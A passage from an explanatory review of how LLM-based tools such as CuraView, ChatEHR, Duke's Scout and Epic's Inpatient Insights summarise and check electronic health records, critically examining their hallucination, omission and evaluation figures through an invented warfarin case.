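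Error detection depends heavily on the quality of the graph. For one patient's record, the first version produced a graph of 240 entries in seven unconnected pieces, including three separate entries for the patient. Better instructions reduced this to 58 entries in one connected graph, partly by grouping individual blood values under the panel they belong to. The same changes raised the F1 score for detecting errors from 55.3 to 79.1.

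Ye and colleagues tested CuraView on 1,103 sentences from the discharge summaries of 50 patients in MIMIC-IV. A model had rewritten some of the sentences to insert errors, for example by changing pneumonia to tuberculosis or aspirin 81 mg to 325 mg. The detector was Qwen3-14B, a small open model they had trained on similar errors in other patients' summaries. It found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were correct, giving an F1 score of 83.1.

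The paper compares this score with 63.9 and 63.1 for two methods that don't use a graph. But those methods used a different judge, Qwen3-Plus, without special training, and their scores covered unsupported statements as well as contradictions. The table compares the methods on both kinds of error together.

| Method | Judge | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text retrieval | Qwen3-Plus | 63.9 |
| Comparing answers to questions about the sentence | Qwen3-Plus | 63.1 |
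| CuraView | Qwen3-Plus | 65.8 |
| CuraView | Qwen3-14B, untrained | 77.7 |
| CuraView | Qwen3-14B, trained | 82.3 |

With the same judge, the graph's advantage was only about two or three points, so most of the claimed improvement comes from the choice of judge and its training.

The test was also easier than checking a real summary. Sentences with inserted errors were much more common than errors are likely to be in practice, and when errors are rarer, a larger share of a detector's flags are false. The listed data sources include no tables of medication orders or laboratory results, so the graph's entries for these presumably come from free text. If that text includes the original discharge summary, the detector's evidence may have contained the correct version of an altered sentence.

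### Links that nobody entered

A graph can only contain what the record contains, and CuraView does not always treat gaps consistently. In one test case, the altered summary said that a patient had a history of heart attack. CuraView correctly flagged this as an error, but graded it as a contradiction because the evidence read "Cardiac history: No records". VeriFact made the same kind of error when it labelled claims "Not Supported" because they were missing from the notes.

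In another case, CuraView flagged a true statement that a patient had received intravenous fluids, because nobody had entered the treatment as a procedure. Here it graded the statement E3, no support, which was the more accurate grade for the evidence it had. The discharge instructions implied the treatment, but the system did not infer it from them.

CuraView was weakest on invented facts, where nothing in the record contradicts the claim. Its F1 score for these was 11.1, compared with 59.4 for medication errors. The scores for individual error types are all well below the overall score, presumably because the system had to name the type correctly as well as notice the error. It may therefore have noticed some invented facts but labelled them as another type of error.

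This weakness matters because invented facts may be the most common error in real summaries. Ye and colleagues ran CuraView on summaries that Meditron-7B, an open medical model, wrote for 25 patients. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences and labelled 38 of those as invented facts. No clinician checked the flags, so it is unclear how many of the 38 were true statements with no entry in the graph.

The graph's links also have no dates. The invented patient's "prescribed" link to warfarin from 2024 would look the same before and after March 2026. Even if her hospital had the letter, the graph would show that doctors stopped the drug only if the text attached to an entry still said so. The graph has a link for drugs that a patient should not take but no general rules about contraindications, so it could connect warfarin to her bleed only if something in her record already did.

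### Answers that cite or quote the notes

Another approach is to make each statement cite the sentence it came from. ArchEHR-QA is a research competition that tests this on questions from patients. Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman organised the first edition at the US National Library of Medicine and describe it in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (2025). Each system received a patient's question, a clinician's shorter version of it and an excerpt from hospital notes with numbered sentences. It had to answer in at most 75 words and cite the sentences it used.

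The organisers paired questions from public health forums with suitable notes from MIMIC, so the person asking is not the patient in the notes. The 100 test excerpts had 26 sentences on average. Annotators had marked each sentence as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant.

Half of the score, called factuality, was the F1 score for citing the essential sentences. The other half, called relevance, averaged six measures of how closely the answer resembled a reference text.

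In the organisers' worked example, a patient already taking medicine for sludge in his bile duct asks why he needed ERCP, a procedure that reaches the bile ducts through an endoscope. The essential sentences are 1, 5, 6 and 7. A sample answer cites 1, 3, 7 and 8. Sentences 1 and 7 make up half of its citations and half of the essential sentences, so precision, recall and F1 are all 50%.

The sample answer also states that an antibiotic was not enough to flush out the stones, and cites sentence 3. That sentence reports pus in the bile duct and advises at least another week of the antibiotic, but does not mention flushing out stones. The factuality score penalises the citation because sentence 3 is not relevant, but it would have gone up if the answer had cited sentence 1 for the same statement. The score measures whether a system cites the right sentences, without checking whether they support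 what it wrote.

Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, tried to prevent this kind of error by quoting. Their system uses Google's open model Gemma 3 27B to pick the relevant sentences and write a short template for the answer. A program then inserts the sentences word for word. If the result exceeds 75 words, the model rewrites it, so many final answers were not verbatim.

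The quoting system scored 42.01%, compared with 30.7% for the organisers' baseline, a single model prompted to answer with citations. The best system scored 53.7%. These scores used preliminary labels and compared answers with the questions and the essential sentences. The organisers later finalised the labels and compared answers with ones that clinicians had written. The quoting system then scored 38.6%, only 0.5 percentage points above the baseline's 38.1%, and the best system scored 46.9%.

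An answer can quote every sentence accurately and still be wrong because of the words the model adds to connect them. In an example from Kovács and colleagues, in the model's template, surgeons performed an emergency repair of a ruptured aorta "due to" three quoted sentences. The third describes how well the wound was healing afterwards, which cannot be a reason for the operation.

A quotation can also leave out a qualifier in another sentence. In the ERCP case, according to sentence 2, doctors left the stones in place because the patient's blood was clotting too slowly. According to sentence 7, they removed several stones a few days later, once clotting was normal. A system that quoted only sentence 2 would mislead the patient about the outcome, even though the sentence is accurate about the first procedure.

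For the invented patient, a system could quote the copied words "on warfarin" from the June note, with a correct citation and date. A doctor who followed the citation would find exactly those words and might not check anything else.

### Finding evidence for a question and for an answer

The 2026 edition of ArchEHR-QA split the work into four tasks, so a team could enter one without the others. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports the leading scores.

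| Task | Measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the patient's question in at most 15 words | Similarity to a clinician's version | 31.2 |
| Select the smallest set of sentences needed to answer it | F1 | 63.7 |
| Write an answer of at most 75 words | Similarity to a clinician's answer | 36.3 |
| Match each sentence of a clinician's answer to its evidence | F1 | 81.5 |

A good answer in different words can get a low similarity score, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers. The two F1 scores are more informative, and they show that systems were much better at finding evidence for an existing answer than at choosing evidence for a question. The two tasks used different numbers of cases (147 and 47), but the gap is large and supports searching again after the model has written its text.

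Majeedi and colleagues' system was the best at selecting evidence. It ran GPT-4.1 five times and kept the sentences selected in at least three runs. It still missed about a third of the essential sentences, even though the model was given the whole excerpt. Some of its other errors were matters of judgement, since 60.2% of the sentences it selected were essential but 77.8% were either essential or supplementary.

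Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, tried to make selection more like matching. Their system, which used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, first wrote several candidate answers with citations, then kept the sentences those answers needed for support. It came third, with an F1 score of 62.9. Majeedi and colleagues did slightly better by selecting sentences directly with an older model, so it is unclear how much it helps to write the answer first.

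The competition does not test what happens when the evidence is missing, because the organisers chose excerpts relevant to the question. Writing the answer first could be risky when the evidence conflicts. If every candidate answer said that the invented patient takes warfarin, the letter about her bleed would support none of them, and the system could discard it as unnecessary.

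## ChatEHR: a model working on live records at Stanford

Most of the tests described so far used stored copies of records. ChatEHR, which Stanford's hospitals built for their own staff, works on live records. A live record grows during the day, and the doctor who asks a question may also decide which parts of it the model receives. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR's design, its first three months of general use and the errors counted in its summaries.

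Doctors use ChatEHR through a chat window inside Epic, where they can ask about one patient at a time. ChatEHR also runs automations, which apply a fixed prompt to many patients' records. Stanford's earlier tool, SecureGPT, was a separate website that was impractical for long histories because doctors had to paste in text from the record.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a doctor wants to ask ChatEHR whether the invented patient with the warfarin error takes an anticoagulant. The doctor first selects a time range and data sources from a menu. The sources include notes, medication orders, laboratory results, diagnostic reports and records from other institutions. Only a third of sessions used every type of data.

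Stanford added these settings in response to pilot users, and a narrower selection can give a faster and less cluttered answer. But the doctor has to choose the records before knowing which ones contain the answer. In the earlier example, the letter about the patient's bleed was 170 days old and the mistaken June note was 80 days old. If the doctor selects the last 90 days, the model receives the mistaken note without the letter that corrects it. The same happens if the doctor leaves out records from other institutions.

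The program then assembles the selected data. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) explains that the engineers first used a reporting database that updates only once a night, so it lacked the current day's results. They tried combining it with live messages from other hospital systems, but the combination was hard to maintain, so they switched to FHIR. Getting complete and timely data through FHIR also took a lot of work. Some content, such as referral records and organ transplant information, still arrives in other formats.

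Shah and colleagues mention that once ChatEHR included outside records, users immediately expected scanned documents too. Apparently it did not include them, so no choice of settings would have helped if the letter about the bleed had arrived as a scan.

Next, the program counts the tokens and selects a model. If the record is too long for that model's context window, the program splits it, sends the parts to several model calls at once and combines the responses. This lets ChatEHR handle records of up to 20 million tokens. Splitting was probably common, since about 65% of queries involved more than 120,000 tokens and the total of 19 billion tokens averages roughly 800,000 per response.

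Splitting the record avoids cutting off old entries but can separate related facts. According to Stanford HAI, each call handles a particular type of data, such as medications, laboratory results or procedures. One call might find warfarin among the medication orders while another processes the letter about the bleed. The final answer would then depend on whether the second call's output mentioned the letter and how the program resolved the conflict. Shah and colleagues do not compare answers from split and unsplit records.

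ChatEHR's prompt instructs the model to use only the data provided and, if the answer isn't there, to explain that the information is either absent from the data or possibly outside the selected time range. This wording is sensible because the provided data don't show which is true. It doesn't help with the 90-day selection, though, because the June note appears to answer the question, so the instruction to mention a gap doesn't apply.

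The developers chose these instructions from three versions. A physician scored 150 responses to questions about ten patients for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The questions covered diagnosis, clinical findings and treatment plans. The developers do not describe a separate test with evidence removed.

Cost can also affect how much of the record a model receives. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 80,465 tasks run on Scout, a similar tool at Duke University's health system. Scout originally had a shortcut for searching a patient's whole history, which users chose for 31.7% of tasks in May 2026. The median task cost $1.51 with the whole history and $0.13 with a 30-day window. By July, Duke had replaced the shortcut with a two-year window.

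Users can still search everything by entering the dates themselves, but a doctor who accepts the two-year window will miss a bleed from three years ago. Yeh and colleagues did not test whether the change made answers worse. They report that the price of the models has fallen by more than 70% since Scout's first deployment, which weakens the case for the shorter window.

### Records from other institutions

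Stanford opened the chat window to about 7,000 doctors and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, on September 9, 2025. In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training and became users. Shah and colleagues report about 23,000 sessions, but they also count 16,427 conversations with 23,633 responses over the same period, so the 23,000 probably refers to responses.

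Use has grown a lot since then. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, a web page updated in August 2026, reports more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions as of July. It gives no new error rates, so the error figures below are for the 2025 system.

ChatEHR loaded records from other institutions, which it obtains through a health information exchange, in more than half of the sessions in the first three months. This is encouraging because the model receives the outside text along with Stanford's own records. However, the figure does not measure how often the outside data affected an answer.

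In one case from the pilot, doctors examining a lymph node biopsy had used almost 70 immunostains, which mark particular proteins in tissue to help identify a tumour. The most specific diagnosis they could reach was "malignant neoplasm of uncertain differentiation", meaning a cancer whose cell type they could not determine. ChatEHR then found a diagnosis of sarcomatoid squamous cell carcinoma in records from outside Stanford. This is a cancer of squamous cells, which line the skin and other surfaces, in which some cells look like those of a connective-tissue tumour.

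Because of this finding, the doctors showed the case to specialists in skin pathology. They reached a definitive diagnosis of poorly differentiated sarcomatoid squamous cell carcinoma. They knew what to look for from the outside diagnosis, and they could test it against the tissue instead of accepting it. A doctor who found the letter about the invented patient's bleed could do something similar by asking her whether she still takes warfarin.

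The developers chose to publish this one user's account of a success, but they do not report how often ChatEHR missed an outside diagnosis or repeated a wrong one.

Patients with the most records from elsewhere may also be the hardest for ChatEHR to serve. Stanford Medicine's *Clinicians can ‘chat’ with medical records through new AI software, ChatEHR* (2025) describes patients who transfer to Stanford for advanced care and bring packets of records, some hundreds of pages long. A Stanford doctor hoped ChatEHR would summarise these packets. It could do so only if the pages reached the system in a form that ChatEHR passes to the model.

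### Counting unsupported claims

Doctors can ask ChatEHR anything, so no fixed set of test questions covers all its uses. Shah and colleagues instead checked summaries from real conversations, since summarising was the most common medical task. They adapted VeriFact, a method Chung and colleagues developed at Stanford for checking text against clinical notes.

1. The program cuts the summary and the patient's record into pieces of 500 characters, each overlapping the next by 50.
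2. For each piece of the summary, it retrieves up to 200 pieces of the record that are closest in meaning.
3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether the retrieved text supports every clinically relevant fact in the piece. It explains its verdict in one or two sentences.
4. A second prompt asks a model to list the unsupported claims from these explanations. The model labels each one a hallucination, meaning that it is absent from the source, or an inaccuracy, meaning that it contradicts the source.

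The researchers ran this check on conversations from one month of the pilot and on a 10% sample from the first three months of general use.

| Measure | July 2025 | September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Absent from the source, per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Contradicting the source, per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
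| Summaries with no more than one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The small drop is weak evidence of improvement, because the users and their questions also changed. The later summaries varied widely. Half had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged between 3.7 and 4.7 each.

A manual review of the pilot errors found that most were of four kinds:

- putting events in the wrong order
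- confusing numbers, such as laboratory values or vital signs
- naming the wrong person as having done something
- misreading the overall plan of care, for example by describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem.

Errors in the order of events can be dangerous even when every event is real. Suppose a summary of the invented patient's record put her bleed before the start of warfarin. A doctor reading it might conclude that her earlier doctors knew about the bleed and still thought the drug was safe for her.

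Duke's clinicians found a similar problem with numbers when they tested Scout on discharge summaries in April 2026. The model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew how doctors write such descriptions noticed the errors. The clinicians caught the problem before any affected text entered a patient's chart, and Duke changed the instructions so that the model copies medication details word for word and does not calculate doses.

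### How reliable the count is

Shah and colleagues' appendix describes the checker's method and prompts but reports no comparison with clinicians' verdicts. Clinicians checked a program's labels for 100 user queries and agreed with 73.5% of the medical labels and 69.5% of the language-task labels. Those labels describe what the user asked for, so the agreement rates don't measure whether the answers were right.

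Shah and colleagues changed VeriFact's splitting, search and judge for ChatEHR, so the original tests of VeriFact do not establish the new version's accuracy. Unlike VeriFact, the ChatEHR checker splits text into pieces of fixed length, which can cut a sentence in two or separate a test result from its date.

Some of these changes could make the error count too high. An error in the overlap between two pieces might count twice. The search can also miss text that supports a true claim, since 200 pieces contain at most 100,000 characters (roughly 25,000 tokens), while most queries involved more than 120,000 tokens.

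The count could also be too low. The judge writes only a one- or two-sentence explanation for each piece of the summary, however many errors the piece contains. The second prompt instructs the model not to look for new errors, so any error left out of the explanation isn't counted.

The combined count of hallucinations and inaccuracies is more reliable than the separate counts. Shah and colleagues define an inaccuracy as a statement that explicitly contradicts the source, but the prompt also counts overstated certainty as an inaccuracy, such as changing a "probable" diagnosis to a "definite" one. The model that assigns the labels receives the summary and the judge's explanations but not the patient's record, so it cannot check the record for contradictions.

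Results from other tests suggest that the total may include false alarms. Cahoon and colleagues checked a sample of answers, also from Stanford records, and found that the record supported 99.2% of the facts. At that rate, a summary would need about 290 facts to contain 2.33 unsupported ones, and ChatEHR's summaries were very probably shorter. But Cahoon and colleagues tested different models on narrower questions, so ChatEHR may really have made more errors.

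At Duke, a manual review of 187 claims made by Scout found no fabricated content. With a sample of that size, the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, and the result does not rule out other errors, such as wrong dates.

Shah and colleagues do not report how many claims the average summary contained, so we cannot convert their count into an error rate per claim. They asked the model to rate the harm that each summary could cause, on a scale from no harm to death, but did not publish the ratings. Severity matters because two unsupported claims could both be trivial mistakes about who wrote a note, or one could concern a drug that the patient must not take.

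### Errors that the count misses

Like other claim-by-claim checks, the count does not include omissions, which can make a series of true statements misleading. Cahoon and colleagues asked models about the history of pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, in a patient with abdominal discomfort. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly listed two alcohol-related episodes, in December 2020 and May 2022, and a checker would have found support for both. The model left out admissions in June and August 2022, when the patient had normal levels of lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in acute pancreatitis. Those later admissions were a reason to consider other causes.

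The count also misses errors that come from the record, such as the false June note when the letter is unavailable. If the checker retrieves both documents, its instructions include no rule for resolving the conflict. They define a fact as supported if the source explicitly states it and unsupported if the source contradicts it, but here one document states the fact and the other contradicts it.

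The checker might, however, detect an error caused by the doctor's settings. Shah and colleagues say it checks against the full patient record. If it searches entries outside the selected 90 days, it could find the letter that the model never received. This would help the monitoring team, but the doctor would already have read the answer.

The monitoring covered only summaries, which made up 30% of the responses in the later sample. Users phrased more of their queries as questions (42.3%) than as requests for a summary (30.6%). The count would not have included an incorrect answer of "no anticoagulants found" unless it appeared in a summary.

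User feedback covers every kind of response, but only about 5% of users gave any. Two-thirds of their ratings were positive. Among the five most common medical tasks, approval ranged from 72.6% for summaries of a patient's history to 95.6% for identifying barriers to discharge. These ratings come from users who chose to respond, and users are unlikely to report a missing fact if they don't know it exists.

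Users may also give less feedback as they become familiar with a tool. Griot and colleagues found that their Belgian assistant received less feedback after the pilot, and they recommend supplementing user feedback with automated monitoring.

Doctors can report more errors when answers are easy to check. ChatEHR's developers were working on links from answers to the record in June 2025, and Shah and colleagues still list them as a planned improvement. Scout already provides a citation for every claim, which the user can click to see the source. These citations make it easier to catch a wrong date or dose, but they don't lead to facts that the answer leaves out.

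### Detecting broken data feeds

A model can give a fluent answer even if part of the record has stopped arriving. If a fault removes laboratory results, for example, the program may pass the model a shorter record without an error message. Stanford tests for this directly in its automations.

For each new automation, the team builds a set of test patients and stores a copy of each patient's record, the prompt and the answers clinicians consider correct. It reruns the test when a model changes. It also periodically extracts some of the records again and compares them with the stored copies. If laboratory results have disappeared, the team knows the problem is in the data feed or in how staff enter the data. A fall in accuracy alone would not show whether the data or the model was at fault.

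Clinicians' feedback could easily fail to reveal this kind of fault. One automation screens 600 charts to find 10 to 40 patients who may be eligible for inpatient hospice care. Clinicians gave it 81% positive feedback, meaning they agreed that a patient was or might become suitable. But if the program passes over an eligible patient because notes are missing, clinicians probably have no suggestion to reject.

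Extracting the records again can reveal missing data only if that data once reached the system. A scan that ChatEHR never received will be missing from both copies. If the test uses a fixed period in the past, it may also miss a fault that affects only new entries. Shah and colleagues describe this test for the automations, not for the chat window. Both fetch data through the same platform, so a fault found in one could well affect the other. However, the test would not reveal that a doctor had selected too short a time range.

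Evidence can also disappear after the program has retrieved it. During testing in May 2026, Duke's team found that Scout's record search could fail after it had begun to return evidence. Scout checked for evidence only once, some time before writing the answer, so it could in principle write an answer with no evidence. The team moved the check to just before Scout writes the answer and added two tests that run before every new release. These tests confirm that Scout has some evidence, but not that it has all the evidence the answer needs.

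## An Epic summary tool that used 5.8% of the notes

ChatEHR leaves the choice of records largely to the doctor. Epic, which makes the records system ChatEHR runs inside, has its own summary tool, Inpatient Insights, or IP Insights. In *Healthcare Intelligence*, a set of Epic slides, McGunigal (2025) listed the tool as already live and counted 374 Epic customers using some form of generative AI.

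In a medRxiv preprint of 31 August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated the tool in a seven-hospital system. The figures here come from Yesil Science's article about the preprint, *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 encounters and used, on average, 5.8% of the available notes. The researchers built a detector that splits a summary into atomic claims and flags hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on 5 and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about 7 of the roughly 60 claims in an average summary.

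Yesil Science's figures do not establish its conclusions that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight facts and ignored more than 94% of the notes. A flagged claim could be a wrong date or an overstated diagnosis rather than an invention, and an unused note may contain nothing new. How bad the figures are depends on what counted as using a note, how the tool chose its notes and what the detector compared the claims with, none of which Yesil Science reports.

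### What "used" could mean

If the software gave the model only 5.8% of the notes, the summary could not include facts found only in the other notes. But "used" could also mean that the summary cited a note or took a fact from it. The model may then have read many more notes, and even an excellent summary could have a low percentage. For example, a summary with 60 claims, each drawn from one note, can use at most 60 notes, which is 6% of a record with 1,000 notes.

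How many notes 5.8% represents also depends on which notes counted as available. Patterson and colleagues found a median of 359 earlier notes for emergency visits in 2022, and 5.8% of those would be about 21 notes. If only notes from the current stay counted and there were 100 of them, the tool would have used about six.

According to Epic's *AI for Clinicians*, Inpatient Insights "analyzes recent patient data and highlights important updates", which suggests that the tool concentrates on new entries. A tool with that purpose will skip most of a long history by design, so using a small share of the notes is not in itself a fault. The danger is that a doctor may mistake the result for a summary of the whole record.

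Two tools could also use the same share of the notes and find very different information. In Myers and colleagues' experiment, o4-mini found five times as many scans when given retrieved passages as when given about the same amount of recent notes. For questions about a patient's history, the 5.8% is more worrying if Inpatient Insights selects notes mainly by date than if it searches for relevant ones.

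Epic describes a wider purpose for its summaries in general. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic incorporates AI into charting*, Brad Fox, the company's director of clinical informatics, says they cover care since the clinician last saw the patient, including care at other organisations. The letter about the invented patient's bleed would fit that description if the doctor last saw her before March. It is unclear whether the tool at the seven hospitals could read such letters.

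### What the 11.79% measures

The detector may have compared each claim with only the notes that the tool used, or with the whole record. The table shows how the results would differ for three possible claims about the invented patient with the warfarin error. In this example, the tool used the mistaken June note but not the March letter, and her hospital has both.

| Claim in the summary | Checked against the notes used | Checked against the whole record |
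|---|---|---|
| She takes warfarin (false, copied from the June note) | Passes | Flagged if the detector finds the letter and trusts it over the June note |
| Her eGFR is 28 (true, from the laboratory table) | Flagged if none of these notes mentions it | Passes if the detector can read the table |
| She has diabetes (false, with no source at all) | Flagged | Flagged |

If the detector was given only the notes the model used, the 11.79% mainly measures how often the model departed from those notes. That would be a poor result for a model with so few notes to read. The figure would also miss errors caused by skipping the other notes, so the share of claims that are false about the patient could be higher.

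If the detector searched the whole record, the 11.79% includes some of the errors caused by leaving notes out rather than by the model's writing, because a claim that matches the selected notes can still conflict with the rest. Other flags could be false alarms, like those VeriFact raised when its search returned too few facts.

The comparison with physicians was too small to establish how accurate the detector is. The detector agreed with the physicians on all but 9 of 295 claims (96.95%). At its overall flagging rate, it would have flagged about 35 of the 295.

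- If all 9 disagreements were false alarms, about 26 flags were right, and the true error rate was 8.8%.
- If all 9 were errors that the detector missed, there were about 44 errors, and the true rate was 14.9%.

A detector that never flagged anything would have agreed with the physicians on 85% to 91% of the claims in these two cases, so 96.95% agreement is less impressive than it looks. Because of chance, 9 disagreements in 295 claims could plausibly reflect a long-run disagreement rate from 1.6% to 5.7%. At 5.7%, the true error rate could be as low as 6% or as high as 17.5%. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the claims came from only five summaries and errors in the same summary are likely to be related.

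The percentage also depends on how the detector splits sentences. Haredasht and colleagues cite an experiment, FactEHR, in which some language models produced up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. Splitting correct sentences into more facts lowers the error rate even if the summary stays the same. The 7 flagged claims per summary are also not directly comparable with the 2.33 unsupported claims in ChatEHR's summaries, because a different checker counted those differently.

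Even if only half of the flags are right, an average summary contains three or four errors. Clinicians seem to have been suitably cautious. In the researchers' survey, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification.

### Different summaries for the same patient

Bodanki and colleagues also compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries. About 126 pairs (32.7%) had identical wording, and about 146 (37.9%) had the same meaning. The second group must include the first, so only about 20 of the 259 pairs with different wording had the same meaning.

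This may be less serious than it sounds, because with 60 claims in a summary, one extra detail could be enough for a pair to count as different. The record may also have changed between the two versions, since new notes arrive throughout a hospital stay. In that case, an unchanged summary would be the worse one. We can't tell whether this happened from how the researchers formed the pairs. With 706 summaries for 445 encounters, there can be at most 261 pairs of consecutive summaries, so they must have made other pairings or generated extra summaries.

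Models vary in what they write from the same source. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier test in which ChatGPT wrote notes from transcripts of medical visits. Across three attempts, it reported only 53% of the clinical elements correctly.

One version of the invented patient's summary might mention the bleed and the next might not, and a doctor who sees only the second would have no sign that anything is missing. A hospital could generate several versions and show the doctor where they differ. The doctor would then see facts that the tool finds only some of the time, but would get no warning about the false claim that she takes warfarin if every version repeats it from the June note.

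### When a small share of the notes is enough

Reading selectively can be reasonable because patient records are repetitive and many notes have little bearing on the decision at hand. *ObGynLongBench* also showed that models answer better from a few relevant facts than from a full history.

*Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department* gives some direct support. Its blinded reviewers preferred the model-written one-line summary in 50.5% of encounters and the physician's in 38.4%, and rated the two equal in the rest. The model-written summaries were also more complete, and the pattern of notes they drew on suggested that the models had selected the most informative ones. But a one-line summary has room for only a few facts, which are likely to be ones that many notes repeat.

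Repetition alone cannot justify using only 5.8% of the notes. Removing the duplicate text that Steinkamp and colleagues found would roughly halve a record, but 5.8% is about a seventeenth. The tool therefore also has to leave out new text, and correctly identify which of it is unimportant.

Repetition also protects some facts much better than others. Suppose a tool chose 5.8% of the notes at random from a long record. If *k* notes contain a fact, the chance of choosing at least one of them is about

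1 − (1 − 0.058)^*k*

If a tool picked 5.8% of the notes at random, the chance of including a given fact would be 95% if the fact appeared in 50 notes, 45% if it appeared in 10 and 5.8% if it appeared in one. A real tool does not choose at random, and a good search could find the single note. But the example shows that facts recorded in few notes are most at risk of being missed. For instance, doctors copy "on warfarin" from note to note, but only one letter records that the treatment ended.

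Selective reading may therefore suit some uses better than others. *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (Lin, 2026), a physician's notes from an Epic user meeting, describes a talk about chart summaries at Hartford. Hospital staff there were delighted with the tool's drafts of the hospital course, but use in outpatient clinics dropped quickly, possibly because recent notes cover most of a hospital stay, while a clinic patient's history may be spread over years. Hartford's version worked mainly from notes, so it could also have missed laboratory values such as the eGFR of 28.

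### Counting what a summary leaves out

Only a count of omissions can show whether the tool chose its notes well. The two error rates have different denominators:

*unsupported rate* = flagged claims / claims in the summary

*omission rate* = missing key facts / key facts that the summary should contain

To calculate the omission rate, somebody has to list the key facts, preferably before seeing the summary, as clinicians did for Haredasht and colleagues.

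Anderson and colleagues, at Oregon Health & Science University and MedStar Health, used such lists to test ambient scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note. Their paper appeared in a Mayo journal, and an industry analysis (Heymann, 2026) wrongly presents it as a Mayo Clinic study of chart summaries. The scribes worked from sound recordings instead of patient records, so their error rate is not an estimate for Epic's tool, but the method of counting omissions can be used for both.

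The researchers played recordings of 14 simulated outpatient visits, averaging 13.4 minutes, to four commercial scribes and a free one. Two clinical experts had already listed the key elements of each visit, such as symptoms, medicines and the plan. Graders then looked for each element in the scribes' notes. The table gives the percentage of elements with each kind of error.

| Scribe | Omitted | Partly correct | Wrong | All errors |
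|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 16.7 |
| B | 17.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 23.2 |
| C | 17.3 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 22.1 |
| D | 18.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 23.3 |
| E (free) | 34.1 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 46.1 |

The mean error rate was 26.3%, or about 21% excluding the free scribe, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. A claim-by-claim check could have found the partly correct and wrong elements, on average about 6% of the total, but would have missed the 20% that the notes left out.

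Nine of the 13 errors that could have caused severe harm or death involved an omission. In the visit of a pregnant woman whose baby was moving less, two of the scribes left out her aspirin allergy. Speech recognition caused some of the omissions, but a 13-minute transcript fits easily into a model's context window, so giving Epic's tool every note would not guarantee a complete summary.

All five scribes correctly recorded the same 35.8% of the elements, and all five failed on only 4.3%. On the remaining 59.9%, at least one scribe succeeded and at least one failed, so most of the errors were avoidable with the technology of early 2025.

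The same method is harder to apply to a long record. An expert can listen to a 13-minute visit and list what matters, but a list for a patient with hundreds of notes depends on how thoroughly the expert read them. If the expert overlooks the letter about the bleed, a summary that omits it will lose no marks for the omission.

A reviewer can instead compare the finished summary with its source and look for gaps. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, did this for 100 visits in San Francisco. GPT-4 left relevant information out of 47% of the summaries, and included hallucinations in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these rates are mostly of historical interest. They also count a summary missing one detail the same as a summary missing ten. The study rated the potential harm of the errors separately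 and found it low on average.

Quality ratings are quicker, but a total score can hide omissions. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs at a Dutch hospital. The median completeness score was 4.5 out of 5 for the model and 5 for the physicians, while correctness was 5 for both. The model's summaries were more concise, which offset their lower completeness, so the total scores did not differ. Other tools may instead add unsupported information. In *Evaluating hospital course summarization*, drafts from a model built into the records system needed less editing than physicians' drafts and were at least as complete, but contained more confabulations.

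Epic has helped build a grader that could measure some of this. WisBusiness' *UW researchers build AI ‘judge’ to grade AI-written patient summaries* (2026), a press release of 25 November, announced that any health system can use it for free. The grader applies a rating scale from *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), which covers both omissions and hallucinations. To find out what Inpatient Insights leaves out, a hospital would have to give the grader the whole record, because the grader cannot detect that the letter is missing if it receives only the notes that the tool used.

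## False and outdated entries in the record

A summary tool that reads every note also reads the false ones, and better retrieval only finds them more reliably. Grounding a summary in the record can make these errors more persuasive. If a model without access to the record wrote that the invented patient takes warfarin, a doctor would treat the claim as a guess. A model with access can link the same claim to a colleague's signed note, and a check against that note will pass even though the claim is false.

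To catch the error, a system needs a reason to doubt the note, which can come from other entries in the record or from general medical knowledge. Most experiments with false statements have tested medical knowledge, which is little help with an entry as ordinary as this one.

### The warfarin entry with and without the letter

Suppose twelve notes at the patient's own hospital contain the words "on warfarin". Eleven date from before March 2026, when doctors elsewhere stopped the drug, and the twelfth is the mistaken note from June. A checker like VeriFact searches for evidence about the claim "The patient takes warfarin".

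If the hospital doesn't have the letter about her bleed, the search returns the twelve notes. The judge's verdict is Supported, with the accurate explanation that notes from 2024 to June 2026 mention the drug. A doctor who reads this explanation may feel more confident than one who saw only the June note, even though eleven of the notes describe a treatment that has since ended and the doctor who wrote the twelfth, in June, copied it from an older one.

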